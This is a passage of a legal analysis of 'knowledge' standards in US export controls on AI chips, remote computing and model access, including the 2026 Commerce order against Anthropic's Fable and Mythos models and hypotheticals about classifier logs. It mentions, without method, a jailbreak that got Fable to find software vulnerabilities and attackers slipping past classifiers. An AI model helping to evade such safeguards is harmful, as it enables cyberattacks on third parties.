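A duty to know intended use is workable for compute providers mainly when the law describes the use in terms they can measure, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A provider may be unable to distinguish training a model to attack power stations from training one to design drugs, because both may use the same chips for the same number of hours. Small-scale misuse is harder still to detect. A hacker who rents one server for a phishing campaign looks like any other small customer, and the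 provider may have no information beyond the name on the account.

Lowering the standard of knowledge from high probability to "should have known" would make little difference, because a provider that questioned a customer would usually get a plausible answer that it could not check.

Asking customers about their intended use is still worthwhile because the provider can compare the answer with their later usage. If a customer says it will run a customer-service chatbot and then spends two months on what looks like a large training run, the provider has a specific reason to ask again, whereas the usage alone would give it little reason. A legal duty to record the stated purpose and compare it with the type and size of the job would suit compute providers better than a general duty to know what their customers intend.

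Lawmakers could instead require providers to inspect the work itself. That would expose trade secrets and personal data and give customers a strong reason to move to a provider in another country. It would also conflict with confidential computing. Selling that service is probably not self-blinding in BIS's sense, because the service has a legitimate security purpose and the provider never received the hidden information in the normal course of business. But under a "should have known" standard, selling it would also protect the provider from liability, unless lawmakers specified which customers could buy it.

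## Presumed knowledge in the rules on AI chips and remote computing

The 2024 proposal would have made compute providers question their customers. After it stalled, BIS gave much of that job to chip suppliers, which its export regulations already covered. BIS did not change its definition of knowledge, so an exporter still knows a fact only if it is aware that the fact is highly probable. But the newer rules specify which facts exporters should find out, and treat an exporter as having knowledge if it fails to get some of those answers.

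### From warning signs to presumptions

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know who will use a chip it makes, and a Chinese company that cannot legally order advanced chips can ask another firm to order them. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled unless the foundry produces particular evidence. As BIS (2026) explained in April, a foundry could overcome the presumption by relying on a designer that BIS had approved, a designer that met published criteria (an "authorized" designer), or an approved company that packaged the chip.

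This presumption concerns the chip, whatever the foundry believes, so a foundry that sincerely thinks it is making a phone processor must still treat the chip as controlled if it lacks the right evidence. The presumption remains in force, and BIS tightened it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that foundries now have fewer ways to overcome it when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The change will affect many legitimate designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

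Also in January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Red flag 28, on cloud services for training AI models, dates from the same period and addresses a similar risk, that a foreign customer can train a model on rented American chips and send the finished weights abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the control on weights, so red flag 28 has lost much of its legal significance even if it stays on the list.

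When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued guidance warning that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a compute provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An exporter could easily know that a Chinese company would rent its chips without knowing of any military purpose, so ordinary commercial rental appeared to remain legal. The November 2026 rule has since made the purpose mostly irrelevant for large customers, but the controls on weapons and military intelligence still apply for smaller ones.

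In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed organisations. Under red flag 29, an exporter that knows its customer has a listed owner has an "affirmative duty" to find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it must resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships. BIS's older guidance told exporters to ask questions when something looked odd and left them to judge the answers. With red flag 29, BIS specified the question, and an exporter that gets no answer cannot assume that the stake is small.

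BIS (2025) suspended the ownership rule for one year in November 2025. Unless BIS extended it, the suspension ended on 9 November 2026, and the duty returned shortly before the rule on remote computing took effect.

BIS has also used licences to require buyers to carry out checks. In January 2026, it published conditions in the Federal Register for licences to sell certain chips to China. The buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A licence condition avoids the question of knowledge, because the exporter has to satisfy BIS about the buyer's procedures before shipping any chips.

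### The trigger in the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. According to the National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, BIS says the aim is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

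An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing capacity to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

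Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It is the number of multiplications and additions, counted separately, that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed it. The National Law Review article gives TPP figures for newer hardware, which reaches the threshold with far fewer chips.

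| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.33 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.22 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3.09 | 4 |

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low compared with the 26,900,000 TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive without a licence. On 16-bit numbers, which developers often use in training, 12,000,000 TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Even at full speed, a customer with that capacity would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that Biden's AI order used to define a large training run. The threshold therefore covers companies that are nowhere near training a leading model, including many that only run models. BIS intended to cover running advanced models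 as well as training them.

Because TPP measures speed, it doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A company that rents 758 H100s for a weekend has access to as much TPP as one that rents them for a year. Law firms summarise the threshold differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to capacity provided to "a company", and advises data centres to track the total for each group of related customers. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive. If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups, it is below the threshold on Katten's reading and above it on WilmerHale's.

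The rule applies whether or not the exporter knows what the customer will do with the computing. It treats a Chinese company designing car brakes the same as one designing missiles. This makes it much easier to apply than the May 2025 guidance, because a data centre operator can find out where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it rents, but often cannot see what the customer is using them for. However, it also means that exporters need licences for a great deal of harmless work.

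BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their use or what the exporter knows, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case the exporter must send BIS monthly reports instead. An exporter that ships without a required licence cannot defend itself by showing that it had no reason to suspect the buyer.

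### Customers' customers and linked sites

A Chinese company could try to avoid the rule by using an intermediary. According to Katten, the rule therefore also covers computing rented by a customer elsewhere if the customer trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. It covers, for example, a Singaporean developer that rents 800 H100s in Japan to build a model for a Chinese bank, even though the data centre has no contract with the bank. The words "provides models" might also describe a developer that sells only online access to its models, in which case some model providers' ordinary business would count under the rule.

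The threshold covers capacity at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which include sites connected only by a digital network if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay below the threshold by giving a customer 400 H100s in each of two cities and letting it use them together. The provision is less effective if the customer divides its work between two unrelated providers, since neither may know about the other. Egan and Heim identified the same weakness in their own scheme for compute providers.

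These provisions make the exporter responsible for information held by parties several contracts away. A chip supplier sells to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, which rents to a reseller, whose customer trains models for someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give suppliers and data centres the information they now need. A data centre may have promised a customer confidentiality or never obtained the right to ask whom the customer serves.

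### Changes of use and existing customers

An exporter's knowledge is judged at the time of shipment, but a data centre can acquire new customers the next day. BIS therefore treats a switch to a prohibited use as a new "transfer" of the chips within the foreign country. The data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this rule and that it has to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

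This division of the work is sensible. The supplier has most influence over the data centre before it delivers the chips and may have none afterwards. The operator can count its customers' chips every day, so it usually has actual knowledge of how much each customer rents. It is less likely to know whom those customers serve.

Some data centres were already providing this much computing to companies from listed countries. BIS gave them 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open important questions about which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

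Some of these data centres may have a bigger problem, because BIS now says that a 2023 control already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a company from a listed country was to use more than half of its computing. BIS encourages firms that broke this requirement to disclose the violation. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that the prohibition existed all along without the industry noticing. An exporter that knew about a Chinese tenant in 2024 but believed the rental was legal would have little defence based on knowledge, because the definition requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law. Its better argument would be that BIS had given no fair notice of this reading.

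### The exception for recommender systems

Intended use does matter in one exception. No licence is required if the computing is only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images or software.

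The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. It therefore has to establish the purpose before it can rely on the exception, whereas under the May 2025 guidance BIS would have had to show that the exporter knew of a forbidden purpose. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty about use, but "exclusively" is a demanding condition. The customer could switch the chips overnight to training a chatbot, and a data centre that cannot inspect the work might not notice.

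It is also unclear how long the exception lasts for existing customers. Katten found a separate statement in the rule's preamble that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### When a data centre refuses to answer

BIS expects an exporter to obtain, and be able to produce, information about how the data centre checks its customers. The checks must cover whether companies or people from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. This is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS wants this information because a Chinese group could otherwise escape the rule by spinning off a foreign subsidiary.

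Under a note to the new section, a data centre that will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance raises a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The exporter can avoid the presumption only by resolving the red flag before proceeding.

Suppose an American server maker agrees to sell 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data centre in Portugal. The 800 chips total 12,665,600 TPP (800 × 15,832), which is above the threshold. Portugal is not one of the five countries where the destination alone creates a licence requirement. The server maker asks about the data centre's customers, and the operator replies that its contracts forbid it to discuss them. Nothing else about the order looks suspicious.

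Under BIS's general guidance, the server maker would have to ask whether there was an innocent explanation, and confidentiality is a good one. If it shipped the servers, BIS would need evidence that someone at the company realised a large Chinese customer was highly probable, and one refusal from a Portuguese data centre is weak evidence of that.

Under the new rule, the refusal creates a presumption that the server maker knows the servers will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company from a listed country. The operator's good reason for refusing does not prevent this, because the presumption also applies when a data centre is *unable* to answer. An operator that is willing to answer may also be unable to give the server maker enough information if one of its customers will not reveal whom it trains models for.

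The server maker can still try to resolve the red flag by getting enough information to verify compliance, which may not require customers' names. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and report that no company from a listed country has access to that much capacity, directly or through an intermediary. A smaller order might also solve the problem. If the data centre had no other advanced chips and no linked sites, 700 H100s would provide only 11,082,400 TPP, so the data centre could not exceed the threshold whoever its customers were. A letter from the operator that only promises to obey the rule would be much less useful, since Cadence had a letter of assurance from its customer and still had to pay.

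If none of this works, the server maker can give up the sale or apply for a licence, which BIS will consider case by case. If it ships without one, BIS can treat it as having had knowledge and seek a civil penalty. BIS would have to prove that the refusal happened and that the server maker had not resolved it, but would not need incriminating internal messages like those it found at Cadence.

The result is less certain if the data centre turns out to have only Portuguese customers. The server maker would argue that nobody can know something that is false, and that the word "presumptively" lets it rebut the presumption by showing who the customers are. BIS could answer that the server maker had to resolve the red flag "before proceeding", and that a licence requirement exists to let the government decide before the chips leave. On BIS's reading, a company could break the rule by selling to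 a secretive but innocent data centre.

A criminal prosecution would be harder because the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful. The US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a jury instruction may not use a presumption to relieve prosecutors of proving a defendant's state of mind. Prosecutors could still use the server maker's decision to ship after the refusal as evidence, but the judge could not require jurors to infer knowledge from it.

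### How close this is to constructive knowledge

Jones Day notes that the rule keeps the existing definition of knowledge, so BIS has not formally adopted constructive knowledge. The presumption also retains a subjective element, because the exporter must have received the refusal or learned that the data centre could not answer. The rule does not presume that an exporter knows about every clue a more careful firm would have found.

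The exporter is aware of the refusal, but the law treats the exporter as also knowing that a large Chinese customer is present. Under the ordinary definition, BIS has to prove that someone at the company drew that conclusion from the refusal. The presumption removes the need for that proof. The law attributes the knowledge to the exporter, which is the essential feature of constructive knowledge.

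The presumption is harsher than constructive knowledge in one respect. The server maker made a reasonable inquiry and learned nothing, which would be a good defence under a "should have known" test but makes it liable under the presumption. The presumption is narrower in other respects. It applies to one type of transaction and one unanswered question, and an exporter that receives satisfactory answers does not have to worry about how a court will later define a reasonable firm.

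BIS expects exporters to hold the information to show that they lack knowledge. If the server maker never asked the data centre for it, the data centre would not have refused a request, so the presumption, read literally, would not apply. But a company that ignored BIS's expectation would give officials strong grounds to infer that it had wilfully avoided the facts. The rule thus removes much of the benefit that an exporter gets from silence under BIS's general guidance.

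The new rule is much stricter than the proposal that BIS withdrew in 2006, which required no inquiry without a red flag and offered a safe harbour. It requires inquiry in every covered sale to a foreign data centre and has no equivalent safe harbour. Its scope is much smaller, though, which may be why BIS could adopt it without reopening the argument over the general definition. The presumption is also in a note to the regulation, so it is harder to dismiss as advice than BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

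The presumption does little about lying, because a data centre that supplies plausible but false customer records has not declined to answer. If the exporter sees nothing wrong with the records, BIS must still prove awareness. An honest operator with strict confidentiality clauses may lose its supply of chips while a dishonest one receives them, at least until somebody checks the records against how the data centre is used.

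### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS may have lacked the legal authority for parts of this rule. It had earlier advised that its rules did not cover cloud computing. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that advice to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, and concludes that the new rule narrows the earlier position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

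The House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clearer authority, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute, and that BIS now claims much of this power through the rule without that change. In its announcement, BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale take as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

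BIS argues that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies from the listed countries, and the new requirement, like the old one, applies to the export or transfer of chips. On this view, BIS is regulating where the hardware goes and what people use it for, as export controls always have, rather than the rental service.

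That argument is strong when an American company ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a large Chinese customer. It is weaker when chips already abroad get a new user, because no chips move, though BIS can reasonably answer that its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. The argument is weakest for data centres that had Chinese customers before the rule and keep them. Those cases involve no shipment or change of use, and WilmerHale observe that the rule does not specify which prohibition the required licence would lift. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, so BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the power, but a company resisting a penalty would certainly cite that support.

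The rule also does not apply to chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it addresses access rather than shipment. For now, a Chinese company can rent 758 H100s in Texas without triggering the new licence requirement, and the unfinished 2024 proposal does not bind the American provider either.

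## Identity and use checks for access to AI models

A customer that buys access to a finished model can misuse it as soon as it has an account, while one that rents chips must first install or train a model. But no US federal law in force requires model providers in general to verify who their customers are or what they want a model for. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal, which it did not finish, would not have covered ordinary model access, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing regulates chips. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by 3 August. That act requires platforms to remove sexually exploitative images within 48 hours of a notice.

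A model provider that sells subscriptions to anyone with an email address and a credit card breaks no general identification rule, but some narrower duties apply. It must not serve people under US sanctions, even unknowingly, and the Justice Department's data-security rule requires checks on the parties to certain restricted transactions. The rule on remote computing also gives data centres a reason to ask model developers which companies those developers serve.

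### The order of 12 June 2026

The closest the US government came to imposing such a rule was an 18-day order to a single company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that let them use it to find software vulnerabilities.

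The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident,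 and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered foreigners living in California, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Ordinary identity checks would not have solved this problem. Anthropic had been asking some users for photo identification since April, but a driving licence does not show that its holder is a US citizen. Nor does a foreign passport show that the order applied to its holder, who may be a lawful permanent resident and so not covered. Business accounts are even harder to check, because the order applied to whoever was using the model, even if the customer was an American company. Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of its customers' employees.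 One customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to evaluate users' nationality.

Commerce's second letter, on 26 June, made Anthropic's checks easier. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer had to establish the nationality of anyone at these organisations, only that an account belonged to one of them. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

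Fable 5 stayed under the original order until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide on 1 July. It had already restored Mythos to a set of US organisations, and was still talking to the government about access for other partners.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have found a way to identify foreigners in the meantime. It had trained a new classifier for one of the models, an automated system that detects dangerous requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government then dropped its rule about who could use the models. Lutnick said in an announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the withdrawal was based on BIS's evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks".

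### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce could issue this order only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. When a person in Toronto asks Fable a question, the provider sends an answer to Canada, but the model's weights stay on its servers.

The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology; a user of Fable never sees its weights or code.

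Commerce could reply that a competitor can extract some of Fable's capabilities by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

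Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. The provider plainly does release the model's answers. But this theory would cover only dangerous answers, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop them, which was in dispute. In its letter, Commerce also named the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone develop.

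The order's breadth was another weakness. Commerce relied partly on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users would obtain the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that this risk had a factual basis, but says that using it to require a licence for every foreigner is unprecedented. BIS has regularly sent "is informed" letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that those letters concerned specific counterparties.

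Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what evidence Commerce had required before acting. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce has withdrawn the order, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

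### What the letter left the provider to know

Section 744.22 contains two prohibitions, and only one depends on knowledge. Paragraph (a), in the text published by BIS, forbids an export without a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is intended for military intelligence in a listed country. To enforce it against a model provider, BIS would have to show that the provider was aware of a high probability that a particular customer had that purpose. Paragraph (b), which Commerce used, does not mention knowledge. Once BIS has informed a company that certain transactions need a licence, the customer's purpose no longer matters. The restriction therefore applied to a Canadian teacher who wanted to plan lessons with Fable as much as to a Russian intelligence officer.

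The provider's knowledge of a customer's identity seems not to have mattered either. Lutnick's wording covered any foreign person, not only those the provider knew or should have known were foreign. If Anthropic had kept Fable open to Americans and a foreigner had got in with a forged US passport, Anthropic would apparently have broken the rule despite checking. That is close to strict liability, as with shipments to organisations on the Entity List. Criminal punishment would have been much less likely because, according to PolicyRisk's summary, the statute reserves it for people who break the rules wilfully.

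The civil penalties alone were a good reason to shut down. BIS's *Penalties* puts the maximum at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS had treated each foreign user as a separate violation, the fines for 1,000 users could in theory have reached about $374 million. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. BIS might have been lenient towards a company that had done its best, but it had not published any standard for how good a nationality check had to be.

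### What developers ask of their customers

The leading developers run their own checks, mostly for customers who want the riskiest capabilities. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* reports that Anthropic's scheme began in mid-April 2026, two months before the order. Most users never have to provide identification. Anthropic asks for it when a user tries to access certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks.

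Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which the user shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. A contractor, Persona, carries out the check and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, for example to decide an appeal. A user who has completed the check can still lose the account for being under 18, opening it from an unsupported location, or repeatedly violating the usage policy. The check establishes the user's identity but includes no questions about intended use.

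OpenAI also asks about purpose in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives security researchers capabilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who could further authenticate themselves as legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals go through government ID and KYC checks. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen account harder to use. Members who refuse to do so keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

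Organisations apply through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which requires extra identification and information about their professional use of the models. The form asks about the organisation, the person applying, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the planned use. Applicants must be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access, and OpenAI warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers may lead to delay or rejection. It also says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

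The three-week-old company from the earlier example could avoid these checks by buying ordinary access through a reseller. If it applied for Daybreak instead, it would have to describe its software testing, and OpenAI could ask whose software it was and whether the owner had agreed. The company could lie, but OpenAI would then have a specific statement to compare with the company's later requests. For example, if the company said it was testing its own website and then started probing a bank's systems, OpenAI would have reason to ask for an explanation.

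It is not always clear how voluntary such restrictions are. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to an article on Mondaq, OpenAI reportedly gave the government approval rights over certain customers. In August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Unless the administration publishes the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a duty to check customers.

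### Bills in Congress

The main federal bills on powerful AI models would regulate how developers test and secure the models, but would not require developers to check who buys access. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, a large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework would have to cover risk assessments, protection of the model's weights and responses to safety incidents, among other things. A developer could add customer checks, but the bill would not require them.

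The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. Foreseeability is normally an objective test, so a developer could not excuse itself by saying that it had not thought of the danger. But the test concerns what a model might do regardless of who uses it, and does not cover what the developer should know about a particular buyer.

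Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's duties to test models, publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside reviews, but mentions no duty to verify customers.

Two other bills deal more directly with misuse. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security had identified as a risk. It would not require companies to find out anything about their customers. According to Steptoe's summary, the AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report certain activity once they "know or believe" it has occurred. This test is subjective, so a developer that carelessly missed the signs would have no duty to report.

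The GUARD Act would require the most extensive checks, but its aim is to protect children. Everyone who uses an AI chatbot would need an account and would have to prove their age with a government ID or another commercially reasonable method. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. A provider could hire another company to do the checks but would remain liable for them.

Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April. Civil liberties groups object that adults would have to show identification before using a chatbot or even some search engines. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conversations. This knowledge requirement, too, concerns the product and its risks,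 not the particular customer.

The Youth AI Privacy Act's design duties would apply to companies "with knowledge" that a user is a minor, so a company that never asked about age might avoid them. The GUARD Act, by contrast, would require companies to ask.

| Bill | Check on customers | Wording on knowledge or risk |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None among the required contents of the framework | "foreseeable and material risk" |
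| Anthropic's draft | None mentioned by Baker Botts | "foreseeable, near-term risk" (Baker Botts' summary) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None mentioned by Steptoe, but a power to cut off users | None mentioned by Steptoe |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | None mentioned by Steptoe | "know or believe" (Steptoe's summary) |
| GUARD Act | Age of every chatbot user | Knowledge or "reckless disregard" (Biometric Update's summary) |
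| Youth AI Privacy Act | None mentioned by Steptoe | "knowledge" that a user is a minor (Steptoe's summary) |

Another bill could help providers that want to check customers voluntarily. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith about AI security risks. The exemption could remove the obstacle that Egan and Heim foresaw in catching customers who divide their work among several providers.

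### When only software has noticed

A model provider can see its customers' requests, but with hundreds of millions of users it has to leave nearly all the reading to software. Anthropic's classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also analyses past use for signs of misuse, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

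Suppose the three-week-old company starts asking a model to find ways into the networks of 40 other firms. A classifier flags 200 of the requests and blocks most of them, but enough get through for the break-ins to succeed. The flags go into a log that no employee opens. The victims, or a regulator, want to show that the provider knew. *Sulyma*, *Viacom* and the Cadence case all concerned what people had noticed, so they do not settle whether the provider knew, but both sides could cite them.

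The provider would first cite *Sulyma*, under which a person does not necessarily know what he has never read. The export regulations also require awareness, and software that gives a request a high risk score is not aware of anything in the ordinary sense. The provider could add that a flag is weak evidence. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and set an especially wide margin for Fable. Suppose attackers send 100 out of every million requests, and a classifier flags 99 of those and 2 per cent of the rest. About one in 203 of its 20,097 flags would be for an attacker's request. Someone who read one of these flags would not be aware of a high probability of an attack.

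Finally, the provider would argue that counting every flag as knowledge would discourage companies from installing sensitive classifiers. A company that installed one would be treated as knowing far more than a company that installed none, and its extra effort would expose it to more liability.

The victims would answer that the provider built the classifier to find customers like this one and decided what it should look for. The provider's system repeatedly refused this customer's requests because they looked like attacks. Having acted on those warnings, the provider can hardly say it never received them. If a junior analyst had read the log, BIS could also treat the analyst's knowledge as the company's. Under the provider's position, replacing that analyst with software would, oddly, reduce what the company is considered to know, even though it held the same information.

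BIS's warning about self-blinding also helps the victims, because the flags reach the company in the normal course of business and a policy of never opening the log looks like a way of cutting them off. But a bad policy alone does not establish wilful blindness. Managers who expect the log to contain some attackers have only general awareness of misuse, which was not enough in *Viacom*. The victims would have a stronger case if someone had seen a summary with this customer at the top and decided not to look further.

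The provider has the better argument when the law requires actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. An unread flag would probably not start the seven-day period in the AI Incident Reporting Act, because nobody would know or believe that anything had happened. Under an objective standard, the victims should usually win if the flags form a clear pattern, just as a bank can have reason to suspect a customer based on records that no employee has put together. A single flag would prove very little under any standard.

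Under a "should have known" standard, the dispute would be about how much of the log a reasonable provider reads, a question no court could answer easily while the technology is so new. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying which patterns of alerts a person must review and how quickly. A provider that never opened the log would then be in breach for skipping the review, and nobody would have to decide whether its software's alerts counted as the provider's knowledge.

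### The case against broad checks

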